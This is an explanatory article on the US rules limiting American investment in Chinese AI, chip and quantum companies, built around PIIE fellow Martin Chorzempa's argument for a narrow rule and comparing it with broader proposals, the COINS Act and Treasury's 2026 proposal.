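# The Peterson Institute on US limits on investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors

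## What the US rules on investment in Chinese technology cover

Since 2 January 2025, US regulations have limited what Americans may invest in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. These are limits on outbound investment, the money that people and firms in one country put into companies abroad. The United States had long screened investment coming in, but general rules on outbound investment were mostly new. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) is a private research institute in Washington that studies trade, finance and the world economy. Martin Chorzempa, a senior fellow there who studies Chinese finance and technology, thought the first version of the limits was a sensible compromise and warned against a broad version.

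### The gap behind the order

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling China advanced AI chips, and many of the tools for making them, without a licence. These were export controls, which limit the sale or transfer of goods, software and technology, and they mostly did not restrict investment. A Chinese start-up that could no longer buy a top American chip could still take American venture capital to design a competing one.

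President Biden moved to close that gap on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (White House, 2023). The order declared a national emergency, which let Biden use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. It required the Treasury to ban some investments and to make investors report others. Its annex named China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only "country of concern".

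Biden was concerned less about American investors' money than about the benefits that tend to come with it, such as prestige, management advice, contacts, help with hiring and an easier path to the next round of funding. Treasury calls these "intangible benefits", and they explain several exceptions in the rule that look odd at first.

The idea of restricting outbound investment predates the executive order. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* (2024), Congress left outbound investment out of its 2018 overhaul of investment screening, and a bill to add it failed in the summer of 2022, so supporters turned towards executive action.

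Treasury then took about seventeen months to turn the order into a working rule. On the day Biden signed it, the department requested comments in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), which argued that existing tools did not sufficiently address the risk from US investments. It received sixty letters, many from business associations asking for clear definitions and a narrow scope. Treasury published a full draft on 21 June 2024 and received over 40 more letters. It issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

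That rule is still in force. President Trump preserved its legal basis by continuing the emergency beyond August 2025 (White House, 2025). Congress put the programme into statute through the COINS Act of December 2025, and Treasury proposed regulations to implement the act in October 2026. Investors still follow the 2025 rule in the meantime.

### Who must comply, and which companies count as Chinese

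The U.S. Treasury Department set out a series of tests in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the final rule. The investor has obligations to the government only if the deal meets all of them.

The rules apply to any "U.S. person", which means any American citizen or permanent resident, any entity organised under US law (including its foreign branches), and anyone in the United States, even a foreign fund manager on a short business trip. A foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a US person, but its parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop it from making a banned investment, and must report any investment it makes that falls under the reporting requirement.

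An American executive at a foreign fund also cannot approve a deal that would be illegal for a US fund. The rule bans this as "knowingly directing" a transaction. Executives can comply by recusing themselves, which means staying out of the decision, the paperwork and the negotiations. The ban applies only to prohibited deals, so an American who directs a foreign fund into a deal that is only reportable does not have to file anything.

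The company receiving the money counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, its main place of business or its legal registration in China, or if the Chinese government controls it. It also counts if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power of its board. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the example of a company incorporated and run outside China that counts as Chinese because six of its ten directors are Chinese citizens.

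Besides being Chinese, the company must do one of the listed kinds of work in chips, quantum technology or AI. A holding company that does none of this work can still fall under the rule if it has a stake in companies that do and either draws more than half of its revenue or net income from them or spends more than half of its capital or operating budget on them. In Treasury's example, a firm gets 30 percent of its net income from one such company and 21 percent from another. The total is 51 percent, so the rule covers the firm. If the 30 percent were capital spending instead of income, the two figures would not be added together and the rule would not cover the firm.

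### Which deals fall under the rule

The rule covers purchases of shares and of anything convertible into shares, such as convertible debt. It covers loans only when they carry features of ownership, such as a cut of the profits or the right to appoint directors. It also covers joint ventures, as well as new plants and offices in China that will do the listed work. Stakes in foreign investment funds are covered if the American investor knows that the fund will probably invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies and the fund then does so.

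The rule does not cover many kinds of business with Chinese companies. An American company can license its technology to a Chinese one, consult for it or buy its products, though export controls may well apply. A bank can wire the money for someone else's deal. It can also underwrite a Chinese company's stock market listing, so long as it does not end up with shares itself.

Whether the rules cover an investment also depends on what the investor knew. Knowledge includes "reason to know", so an investor who never asked can be as liable as one who ignored the answer. Treasury expects a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which includes questioning the company, seeking written assurances from it, searching public and commercial databases, and watching for evasive replies. Treasury does not publish a list of covered companies.

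The theory of intangible benefits matters most in the exceptions to the rules. The largest exception is for publicly traded securities. An American may buy shares of a Chinese chipmaker on any stock exchange, in any currency, as long as the purchase brings no rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder. In its 2023 request for comments, the U.S. Treasury Department said such investments are unlikely to convey both capital and intangible benefits. Someone who buys a few thousand shares through a broker, for example, does not advise the company's managers. Sanctions separately bar Americans from buying the securities of certain Chinese companies, as Gibson Dunn points out, even if those securities are publicly traded.

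Treasury broadened this exception in its guidance of 23 December 2025, which also dealt with subscriptions agreed before a company's shares begin trading, according to the law firm Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Under the same guidance, the exception also covers follow-on offerings, in which a listed company sells more shares, according to Mondaq's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026). These sales put new money into the company, so the exception now covers more than trades between existing shareholders.

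Several smaller exceptions follow the same logic or protect existing business:

- A passive investor in a fund (a limited partner) is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises by contract not to use its money for a covered deal.
- Mutual funds and index funds registered in the United States are exempt, as are derivatives that give no claim to shares.
- An American buyer may take over the whole Chinese stake in a company, provided the company no longer falls under the rule afterwards.
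- American parents may keep funding work that their Chinese subsidiaries were already doing before 2 January 2025.
- Employees may accept shares or stock options as pay.

### What the rule bans and what it makes investors report

If a deal is covered, the Chinese company's activity determines whether the deal is banned or must be reported. In semiconductors, the ban covers investment in companies that make chip-design software, the main equipment for producing chips in volume, or advanced chips. Logic chips, which do the calculating, count as advanced if they are made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less, and flash memory counts if it has 128 layers or more. The ban also covers advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, and large supercomputers. Investments in all other chip design, manufacturing and packaging must be reported, even if the company makes simple chips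 for washing machines.

The rule bans investment in companies that develop quantum computers or make their critical components, and in companies that build certain quantum sensors and networks. It has no reporting tier for quantum technology.

AI gave Treasury more trouble, because the same model can help write advertisements or pick targets. The 2023 request for comments sorted AI companies only by what their software was for. The 2024 draft added a second measure, the amount of computation that went into training a model, and offered several possible thresholds for the ban. The final rule uses both measures:

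| What the Chinese company develops | Result |
|---|---|
| An AI system designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or one it intends for such use | Prohibited |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations | Prohibited |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Any other AI system designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Notifiable |
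| An AI system it intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notifiable |
| Any other AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notifiable |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The threshold for biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, is a tenth of the general one.

Gibson Dunn reports that Treasury chose the 10²³ threshold because it catches the lower end of the large models released by 2024, and that Treasury also considered how many known models came from China. Some commenters wanted the ban to start at 10²⁶, since ordinary commercial models had already reached 10²⁵, but Treasury kept it at 10²⁵. Both positions had merit. Computation is at best a rough proxy for danger, but investors can ask a company for a figure, which they can't do for its military intentions. As training runs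 grow, though, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary products, so the rule calls for Treasury to reassess the thresholds periodically.

A deal that would otherwise only have to be reported is prohibited if the Chinese company is on certain US government blacklists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List of firms under export restrictions.

### A worked example

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $20 million for a tenth of a private AI developer in Hangzhou. The company sells a chatbot to businesses, has no military or police customers, has no plans in cybersecurity or robotics, and is on no blacklist. The fund is a US person, the company is Chinese, and buying private shares is a covered deal, so how the rules treat the deal depends on how much computation was used to train the model. A common rule of thumb, which is not part of the regulation, is to count about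 six operations per model parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text.

If the company's largest model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. That is below every threshold, so the fund can invest without notifying anyone.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The fund may still invest, but must report the deal. If the company had trained that model mainly on protein sequences, the same number of operations would mean the investment was banned.

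If the model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the fund may not invest in the company at all. If the company later listed in Hong Kong, the fund could buy its shares on the exchange, with ordinary shareholder rights and subject to any sanctions. The model would be no less capable, but the fund would no longer be the kind of investor who meets with the founders.

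The U.S. Treasury Department counts the training of every component model towards the total. When a company builds a model by transferring knowledge from another one, Treasury counts the training of both. The company with the 7-billion-parameter chatbot would therefore fall under the ban if it had trained the chatbot on the outputs of the 400-billion-parameter model. Treasury did not distinguish in that answer between a company's own larger model and somebody else's. This matters a good deal for small developers, because training small models on the outputs of big ones is common.

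The fund does not have to monitor the company after closing, and the original investment does not become illegal if the company builds a bigger model two years later. But if the fund knew at closing that the company would very likely build such a model, the ban could apply from the start. Putting in more money later would be a new deal that has to pass the tests again.

### No government review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies deal by deal. Officials from several agencies can clear a proposed purchase, attach conditions to it or send it to the president to block. Treasury's guidance rules out case-by-case review for the outbound programme, and the investor alone must work out whether a deal is banned, reportable or free of any duty. The closest the programme comes to individual treatment is an exemption that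 an investor can request on the ground that a deal serves the national interest.

Because investors assess their own deals, they avoid the long wait that a CFIUS review can involve, but they also get no official approval. An investor must report a notifiable deal within 30 calendar days after it closes. If the investor learns only after closing that the rule covered the deal, the 30 days run from that discovery. Treasury may send nothing beyond an acknowledgement of receipt. The reports are meant to show officials where American money goes and to inform later changes to the rule.

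Investors who break the rule by mistake can face a civil penalty. When Treasury issued the rule, the maximum was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, and the fixed sum rises with inflation. For the Hangzhou investment, the maximum would be $40 million. A wilful violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also force the investor to sell the investment.

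The programme is small by the standards of financial regulation. The US Treasury estimated that about 318 deals a year might fall under it, and that compliance would directly cost investors a total of $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year. It considered covering whole sectors, such as all AI regardless of use, and concluded that this would have a significantly greater economic cost. Treasury also conceded that investors from other countries, including some that are not US allies, might replace Americans in the banned deals, but it did not estimate how often this would happen.

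## Chorzempa's case for a narrow rule

In the title of a PIIE post published the day after President Biden signed the order, Chorzempa called the restrictions a sensible compromise and predicted more tightening. The prediction came true in December 2025, when Congress widened the programme. The Hinrich Foundation's trade reading list *The US restricts outbound investment to China* (2023) includes the post and sums up Chorzempa's view the same way.

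Chorzempa explained his thinking a day later in *Outbound Investment Controls*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter. Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research institute, also took part. The investment programme then consisted of an order and a request for comments, so all three were partly guessing what the rule would become.

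Chorzempa was giving his own view, and PIIE's scholars do not seem to have testified to Congress about these rules. In May 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study China, devoted a panel to outbound investment. The panel's witnesses came from the American Enterprise Institute and the Center for a New American Security, according to the commission's *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024). PIIE's Mary Lovely testified the same day, but on the trade panel.

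### Why have a rule at all

Chorzempa accepted the basic argument for the order, that American investors could still fund Chinese companies trying to make the products American firms could no longer sell to China. If enough of these companies succeeded, China would no longer need the American products, and the export controls would stop working.

Some people who shared his dislike of broad restrictions thought this gap did not exist. In a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2023), Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired the committee, and six colleagues opposed a Senate provision on outbound investment. They argued that export controls already prohibit the transfer of know-how abroad, and they wanted full sanctions on Chinese military companies instead.

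Richard Ashooh, a former Commerce Department official working for the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, took a position between the two. In testimony printed in the House Financial Services Committee's *Combatting the Economic Threat from China* (2023), he agreed that American money could end up financing technology under export controls. But he thought the government might fix this by changing its existing powers, since the export rules already counted financing as a form of "support by U.S. persons".

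Chorzempa was content with a new programme as long as it was small and carefully written. He said the first bills in Congress were very broad and failed. Some Republicans were among the idea's main backers, while others objected to giving the government new powers to question private investments, an objection he thought sincere. Congress in effect told the administration to act alone, without agreeing on what the programme should cover.

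Benson said the order had seemed imminent since October 2022, but that the large effect of that month's chip export controls slowed it down and gave Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and others time to argue for a narrow scope. Chorzempa was glad of the delay because he could think of many ways a rushed rule could go wrong.

### What a broad rule could cost

Chorzempa listed these dangers briefly, without figures. They are easier to judge now that there is a final rule to compare them with.

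Chorzempa worried first about investment in allied countries. Suppose a private Korean electronics group earns a tenth of its revenue from a chip-packaging plant in China. If the rule covered every company with such a subsidiary, an American buying a stake in the group would have to file a report or drop the deal, even though most of the money might never leave Korea. Treasury's final rule avoids most of this problem, because a parent with such a small share of its business in China would fall well short of the rule's 50 percent thresholds.

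A badly written rule might also cause an unintended financial decoupling, with American and Chinese investors withdrawing from each other's markets. Investors have to judge for themselves whether the rule covers a deal, so if its limits are unclear, cautious lawyers will advise against some legal deals.

There is some evidence for this concern. Brian Reissaus, who was the senior career official for CFIUS until 2023, contributed to the executive order. In July 2025 he told a House subcommittee that ambiguities in the regulations complicate compliance, and that definitions closer to the security risks would help (House Financial Services Committee, *U.S. Policy on Investment Security*, 2025). But complicated compliance is much less serious than decoupling, and the exceptions for listed shares and index funds still leave a large channel for investment.

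Chorzempa also worried about American companies with operations in China. The final rule lets them keep funding what their subsidiaries were doing before January 2025, so existing business is fairly safe, but a new plant or a move into advanced chips may not be. The harm he feared is real for such projects, although Treasury would presumably say the rule is meant to stop them.

He also thought a broad rule could damage the United States as a global financial centre. A foreign fund has to keep its American partners out of any prohibited deal, and may find it easiest to hire non-Americans instead. Paul Rosen, the Treasury official responsible for the programme, acknowledged in a Lawfare podcast that the rule's possible reach beyond US borders had become a point of discussion. Treasury expected the programme to affect only a few hundred deals a year, which is too few to do New York much harm,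 but a rule covering every Chinese technology company could do more.

Schneider, by contrast, asked why the government should stop at three technologies when a White House list had fifteen, if it mostly wanted to collect information. This is a good question, because most of the harms Chorzempa lists come from bans and delays. A broad duty to report deals after they close, combined with a narrow ban, would avoid many of them, though every investor would have to find out whether a company did any of the listed work.

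Schneider also criticised the treatment of AI. Treasury's first approach sorted AI by specialised uses, and he pointed out that a general model like GPT-4 could make that approach obsolete. The computing thresholds in the final rule partly met his objection.

### What American investors add

Chorzempa said the key question was "How indispensable is US venture capital to Chinese firms in these sensitive sectors?" He thought the money was fairly interchangeable. A Chinese fund's money can pay the same engineers as a Californian fund's, so if money were all that mattered, a ban would mainly change who earned the profits.

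The advice and contacts that Treasury calls intangible benefits are the harder part. Chorzempa compared an American investor with a Chinese one who had spent years at an American venture capital firm. The Chinese investor has already learned the trade, and no rule on outbound investment can undo that. Chorzempa had not seen a rigorous argument that Chinese companies got a huge boost from having Americans in their funding rounds, but he said he didn't know whether they did.

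Three months earlier, McHenry (2023) had put much the same question to the government in a letter to Yellen. He asked for up to ten examples of know-how that American investors had transferred to Chinese developers of the technologies in question, and whether investors from other countries could have supplied it. This is the right comparison, because banning an American fund does not slow a start-up down if a fund in Singapore can give it the same help. McHenry also asked for an estimate of the delay to China, compared with doing nothing, using export controls alone or imposing full sanctions.

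In his letter, Chorzempa cited China's 2022 current account surplus of $417.5 billion, meaning it earned far more abroad than it spent there, and its reserves of about $3 trillion. He also cited SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, which had raised its research spending by 15 percent and its gross profit by 65 percent since the United States restricted investment in it.

This makes it hard to believe that China as a whole is short of money, but it is weaker evidence about start-ups. A country can export capital on a huge scale and still have few investors who will back a risky young company, and a central bank's reserves don't fund such companies. SMIC was already a big, established business, and it might have grown even faster without the restrictions. However, McHenry claimed that American venture investment in China, at its height, had gone mostly to later-stage companies. If so, a shortage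 of early backers would matter less.

In an earlier letter to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, McHenry (2022) complained that the debate rarely compared direct investment with credit and revenue, which often matter far more to a business. A company that can borrow easily and has strong sales may not need American investment.

Supporters of restrictions tended to take the value of American know-how for granted. In *Reining in outbound investment is long overdue*, a July 2023 opinion piece, Awan argued that American investors' expertise and networks can give Chinese start-ups a significant advantage, and cited deal counts to show the scale of the problem. Those counts show that Americans took part in the deals, but not what the start-ups learned from them.

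Schneider replied, more persuasively, that the most sought-after Chinese firms, apparently ones close to Beijing's plans for self-reliance, kept including American investors in their funding rounds. He called this a revealed preference, the economists' term for a preference inferred from people's choices. The argument has some merit, because a Chinese founder who accepts American money takes a political risk and presumably wants something in return.

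That something could be good advice, a higher price for the shares, or an easier path to a foreign stock market listing, and the deal would look the same from outside in each case. The investors also chase winners, so we would expect to find them in the hottest companies even if they had done nothing to help those companies succeed.

Benson favoured collecting more data. Treasury planned to require reports only after a deal had closed, which she took as a clear sign that the department wanted information. She wasn't sure the results would justify the programme. Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2022), a scholar of international studies at Indiana University, had already told the Senate Banking Committee that existing data on US investment in China were too coarse to judge the security implications of individual deals. She too favoured notification, to learn the size of the problem.

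The reports can only partly settle Chorzempa's question. They can show which Americans invest in which companies, but not easily whether a company would have done worse without those investors. Prohibited deals, which involve the companies that worry the government most, should produce no reports. The information may also lead to more restrictions. Rhodium Group, a research firm that tracks Chinese investment, wrote in *Big Strides in a Small Yard*, its analysis of the order, that it expected officials to use the notifications to inform later limits.

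### What Americans learn in return

Chorzempa also thought that American investors might give the United States useful knowledge about China. He began with McHenry's argument that a US ban protects China. CFIUS keeps Chinese investors off the boards of sensitive American companies because they might learn secrets there. By the same reasoning, an American on the board of a Chinese AI company is a risk to China. McHenry's letter to Yellen accused the administration of hoping to "rescue China from these risks before Beijing can".

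Chorzempa had some sympathy with this. He thought many people assumed that the United States was ahead in everything and that any contact helped China more. In his view, Chinese companies were doing interesting work in sensitive technologies, and US security could benefit from having American investors involved. Benson argued similarly that less contact with Chinese industry leaves policymakers less able to tell where China is pulling ahead.

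The comparison with CFIUS is clever, but I don't think it gets McHenry all the way to his conclusion.

A director learns about a company and advises it in the same meetings. McHenry himself said American venture firms take control, board seats and confidential technical information when they invest, and investors that involved are also the most likely to pass on contacts and advice. It matters which side gains more, and that probably varies by company.

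Chorzempa also did not explain how insights from a Chinese boardroom would reach US officials who could use them. A director normally owes confidentiality to the company, and an American venture capitalist has no general duty to brief the US government.

Schneider suggested that the order rested on a judgement that the help to an adversary outweighed whatever Americans learned. Chorzempa called this completely valid but offered a historical counterexample. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, once wanted to keep digital telecoms equipment out of China because analogue networks were easier to tap. When the agency realised that China would buy digital equipment from someone else, it decided that American companies should sell it, so that the United States would at least know what was in the network and where it was weak.

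GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, supports part of this story. It examined sales of advanced telecoms equipment to China. In 1994 the Commerce Department found that foreign suppliers could provide one important type, used for high-speed transmission, which meant that refusing American licences would achieve little. But officials gave GAO other reasons for relaxing the controls: the end of the Cold War, the expiry of the allied control system and a wish to reduce the burden on exporters. Those reasons neither confirm nor rule out the NSA's change of mind.

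The sales also posed a military risk. In 1994 AT&T shipped equipment to a joint venture in Guangzhou that was half owned by a company under the control of a Chinese military agency. Defense Department officials told GAO that such equipment could improve the Chinese military's command networks. Chorzempa could fairly answer that China would have bought it elsewhere.

Chorzempa's telecoms analogy depends on whether American investors offer Chinese companies something that others can't. If other investors can provide equally good backing, a ban gains the United States little and reduces its insight into those companies. If they can't, the ban does slow China down, and the telecoms case is a poor guide. Investing also probably provides less insight than making telecoms equipment, because the maker of a telephone switch knows how it works, while an investor knows only what the managers choose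 to share.

### Allies and imitation

Schneider estimated that the United States and its friends would make up about two-thirds of the world economy, against at most a third for China and its friends. Chorzempa thought this was crucial. If American restrictions went too far, or reached too far into other countries, they would alienate those friends and make a coalition harder to build. He said the United States sometimes has to go first, because other governments don't want to bear the costs, and sometimes has to hold back. In both cases it has to persuade its allies that the security reasons are real.

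The history of Cold War export controls gives his case some support. Western allies coordinated those controls through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of that system, found that it caused tensions and jealousies that disrupted US alliances, even though conditions for cooperation were better than they are now. According to the study, similar conflicts are likely as today's controls expand. Investment rules may cause less friction than export controls because they bind mainly Americans, but both raise much the same problem of costs that fall unevenly on allies.

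At the May 2024 hearing, Chorzempa's colleague Lovely similarly warned that the United States had to make its intentions clear to its allies or risk repelling them, but she was talking about revoking China's normal trade status, not about investment rules. Michael Wessel, who co-chaired the hearing, disagreed with the general approach. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he did not want the country "to wait for laggards to come along".

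The United States has since found a blunter way to get partners to cooperate, through trade agreements. WITA's *A Great Wall Around China*, an article on the website of a Washington trade association, describes nine of them, with partners including Malaysia, Indonesia, Argentina and Taiwan. None of the agreements names China, but the article argues that their provisions amount to a strategy for containing it. So governments will agree to a lot when their trade with the United States is at stake. Chorzempa thought a coalition needed members who believed in the policy, and the agreements don't show whether these governments do, or whether they will enforce it when doing so hurts them.

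He also feared that China would copy American methods. The United States had shown that it would exploit its control of key points in supply chains, and China might do the same in industries that it came to dominate. This fear is reasonable, but it concerns export controls more than venture capital. McHenry and his colleagues noted that nobody in the Chinese Communist Party was proposing to stop Chinese nationals from taking over American technology companies. China could copy the export controls whether the United States chose a narrow investment rule or a broad one.

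## The case for wider restrictions

Matthew Pottinger, President Trump's deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, thought Biden's plan did not go far enough. In January 2024 testimony, printed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024), he called the draft rules "a good start" and listed ways to extend them.

Pottinger argued that private Chinese companies cannot refuse the state. A 2017 law obliges every organisation to help with intelligence work, and a policy called military-civil fusion moves commercial technology into the armed forces. An American who funds a company's commercial work therefore can't be sure the money won't also support its military work. Investors also struggle to check this, because Beijing has shut down or pressured the firms that research Chinese companies for foreigners.

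That last point is a problem for the 2025 rule, under which investors are expected to find out what a company's AI is for and how much computation went into it. They would have to find out much less under a ban on a whole sector. A wide rule can therefore be clearer than a narrow one, which could ease Chorzempa's concern that unclear limits would scare investors away from legal deals.

Pottinger wanted to restrict whole sectors instead of naming companies one at a time. He suggested adding biotechnology, robotics, space technology and even some green energy. He also wanted the rules to cover shares in listed companies and existing American investments, and to ban deals instead of only reviewing them. But his argument sets no obvious limit on which sectors to restrict, because if every Chinese company is at the state's disposal, battery makers raise the same concern as chipmakers.

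The other witness, Peter Harrell, had worked on international economics in Biden's White House. He also preferred restricting sectors to blacklisting individual companies, and cited SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance technology firm. Americans invested in it as early as 2017, but the US government only understood its role in Xinjiang in 2019, so a blacklist would have come two years late. Still, Harrell wanted to start with a few technologies, because agencies and companies would have to learn how to run such a programme and Congress could add to it later. In practice this is close to Chorzempa's view, except that Harrell was keener on legislation.

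### American money against American policy

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute argued more bluntly to the U.S.-China Commission in May 2024 that the United States was working against itself. In *Funding Your Opponent’s Technology Is Not Competing*, Scissors (2024) complained that the country subsidised chip factories at home while Americans invested in competing ones in China, and that it restricted exports of technologies that American money could help China develop. Chorzempa accepted the second complaint, which was the basic reason for the order.

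Scissors was angriest about the lack of data. The government published no breakdown by sector of American holdings of Chinese stocks and bonds, so nobody could tell whether the money went to "surveillance or shoes". In its 2023 request for comments, Treasury even asked the public to supply figures. Scissors wanted Congress to require annual breakdowns.

But nobody can know that the money is doing much harm without knowing where it goes. Scissors conceded that better disclosure might show little American investment in risky sectors, but he argued that such investment could still grow, since investment in China had surged before.

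Scissors's proposal was more modest than his tone. Congress would ban all American investment in three to six critical sectors and review the list every two to four years. If it couldn't agree on a list, it would ban investment in any activity for which the government had recently denied export licences and CFIUS had barred foreign buyers. Like Chorzempa, he thought bans should start cautiously because they would have unexpected results. They disagreed mainly about how much a ban should cover within those sectors, since Scissors would have included ordinary share purchases.

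Scissors also thought the costs would be trivial. He imagined a ban on half of the growth in American holdings of Chinese securities between 2017 and 2020, with investors losing three percentage points of return. He put the loss at not much more than $3 billion a year. Based on his own figures, it would be about $13 billion a year, since holdings grew by nearly $900 billion and investors would lose 3 percent of half of that. That is still small relative to the US economy, but the estimate applies more to shares than to the private deals that worried Chorzempa.

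Scissors called it "absurd" to invest in China to learn about Chinese technology. Private investors don't invest for that purpose, he said, and would not brief officials unless the government forced them to, which would provoke Beijing. This is a strong reply to Chorzempa's suggestion that American investors help the United States learn about China. Scissors added that, if such knowledge were so valuable, the United States might as well hand over its own inventions. That argument is less fair, because Chorzempa was talking about cases where China could get the same help elsewhere.

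### Know-how that export controls miss

Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security and Sarah Bauerle Danzman of Indiana University took a middle position. They agreed with Chorzempa that China can easily replace passive American money, but they were more confident than he was that active investors bring something valuable.

Kilcrease (2024), in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, used the example of a chip factory to explain what export controls miss. The controls can stop an American company from sending the factory restricted technology, but they don't stop an American investor from helping its managers run a complicated supply chain, keep skilled workers and find a strategy for a brutal market. Few companies can do all this, and Kilcrease thought American firms were especially good at it. Chorzempa had asked for a rigorous argument that American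 involvement gives Chinese companies a large boost. The factory example explains how that could happen but gives no evidence of how often it does.

Kilcrease also conceded that foreign investors could quickly replace both American capital and expertise. If so, allies would need to adopt similar rules, as she and Chorzempa both thought.

She recommended bans where the government already knew enough to object, such as weapons technology, advanced chips and the most powerful AI systems. Americans would have to report a broader set of investments, which would at first include passive ones. Neither she nor Bauerle Danzman wanted officials to review each deal. Bauerle Danzman (2024) explained that CFIUS examines American businesses, which the government knows fairly well, and that the investors involved need its approval. The government doesn't know a start-up in Shenzhen as well, and the start-up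 doesn't need its approval.

Kilcrease predicted that the 2023 plan's AI ban would cover almost nothing, because it was limited to software exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and AI nearly always has other uses. She recommended adding a limit based on computing power, which Treasury later did.

Bauerle Danzman wanted Treasury to define the intangible benefits it was worried about. Her test would cover a deal if the American investor took part in important decisions, supplied management expertise, or gained control or lesser governance rights. She warned that investors might otherwise switch to consulting, loans to start-ups or research partnerships with universities.

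The best criticism of the programme's design is probably that it regulates advice only when it comes with an investment, which is odd if advice is the problem. The 2025 rule covers a purchase of private shares even if the buyer gives no advice, but it lets an American advise a Chinese chipmaker for a fee, subject to export controls.

She agreed with Chorzempa on a narrow set of sectors, but she also proposed barring Americans from buying shares in certain Chinese companies even after they list on a stock exchange, which was closer to Pottinger's position. Venture investors usually wait years for a listing before they can sell. With fewer potential buyers at that stage, early investors would expect a smaller payoff and might stay away.

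### What Congress added

The COINS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gave the programme the statutory basis that Harrell, Scissors and Kilcrease had wanted. A later president could have cancelled Biden's order. The Act's provisions last for seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

Congress added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern. The law firm White & Case expects this to have little effect, because US sanctions already restrict dealings with those countries (*NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*). Stan (2026) reports in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that Venezuela doesn't currently meet the definition in Treasury's draft.

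The Act also added hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, and high-performance computing. More importantly, it lets Treasury decide which technologies within each sector are off limits to investors and which they can invest in but must report. Treasury can add new sectors after consulting Congress and the public. A separate part of the Act authorises sanctions on certain Chinese companies, which was closer to the approach McHenry preferred.

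Congress widened the definition of a Chinese company to include any entity under the "direction or control" of Chinese persons, and left Treasury to define that phrase, as the law firm Sidley (2026) notes. Congress also narrowed the definition by leaving out the 2025 rule's 50 percent test for holding companies, an omission that White & Case points out.

The Act also gives investors some help. It exempts very small deals and more of banks' routine work, and requires Treasury to set up a way for investors to get non-binding feedback on whether a deal is illegal. It also provides for a public database of covered companies, which the Congressional Research Service reads as optional and White & Case as compulsory. Treasury must report to Congress every year on enforcement and the programme's effects. This only partly meets Kilcrease's request for an independent evaluation, because Treasury runs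 the programme.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the Act does not itself ban any deal. Congress let Treasury write narrow bans, broad bans or rules that mostly require reporting.

### What Treasury proposed

Treasury chose broad bans in the proposal it published on 22 October 2026. It is taking comments until 7 December, so the details may still change. The final rule is due by 13 March 2027, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

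The table draws on Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) and the law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026).

| Subject | 2025 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Ban, report or no duty, depending on use and training computation | Ban on investing in any covered company that develops an AI system |
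| Biotechnology | No separate sector | Ban covering drugs, biofuels, toxins, new materials, sequencing, laboratory automation and brain-computer interfaces |
| Chips | Ban on advanced chips, design software and the main production equipment | Wider ban, adding high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips and optical parts for AI data centres |
| Chinese companies | Location, registration, government control or at least half Chinese ownership | Also companies whose management a Chinese person can direct |
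| Americans running foreign firms | Duty to stay out of prohibited deals | Also a duty to report notifiable deals they direct |
| Blacklists that turn a reportable deal into a banned one | Several, including the Entity List | Also the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and a forthcoming biotechnology list |

The proposal calls AI systems "super intelligence systems", following an executive order in which Trump renamed AI. The ban also covers less capable systems than the name suggests. According to Rhodium Group, the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

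Rhodium Group says Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. That is a fair criticism of a fixed threshold, but Treasury could have adjusted the thresholds regularly, as the 2025 rule already allowed for, or asked for reports on the smaller developers. The proposal goes well beyond the ban Kilcrease had wanted on investment in the most powerful systems.

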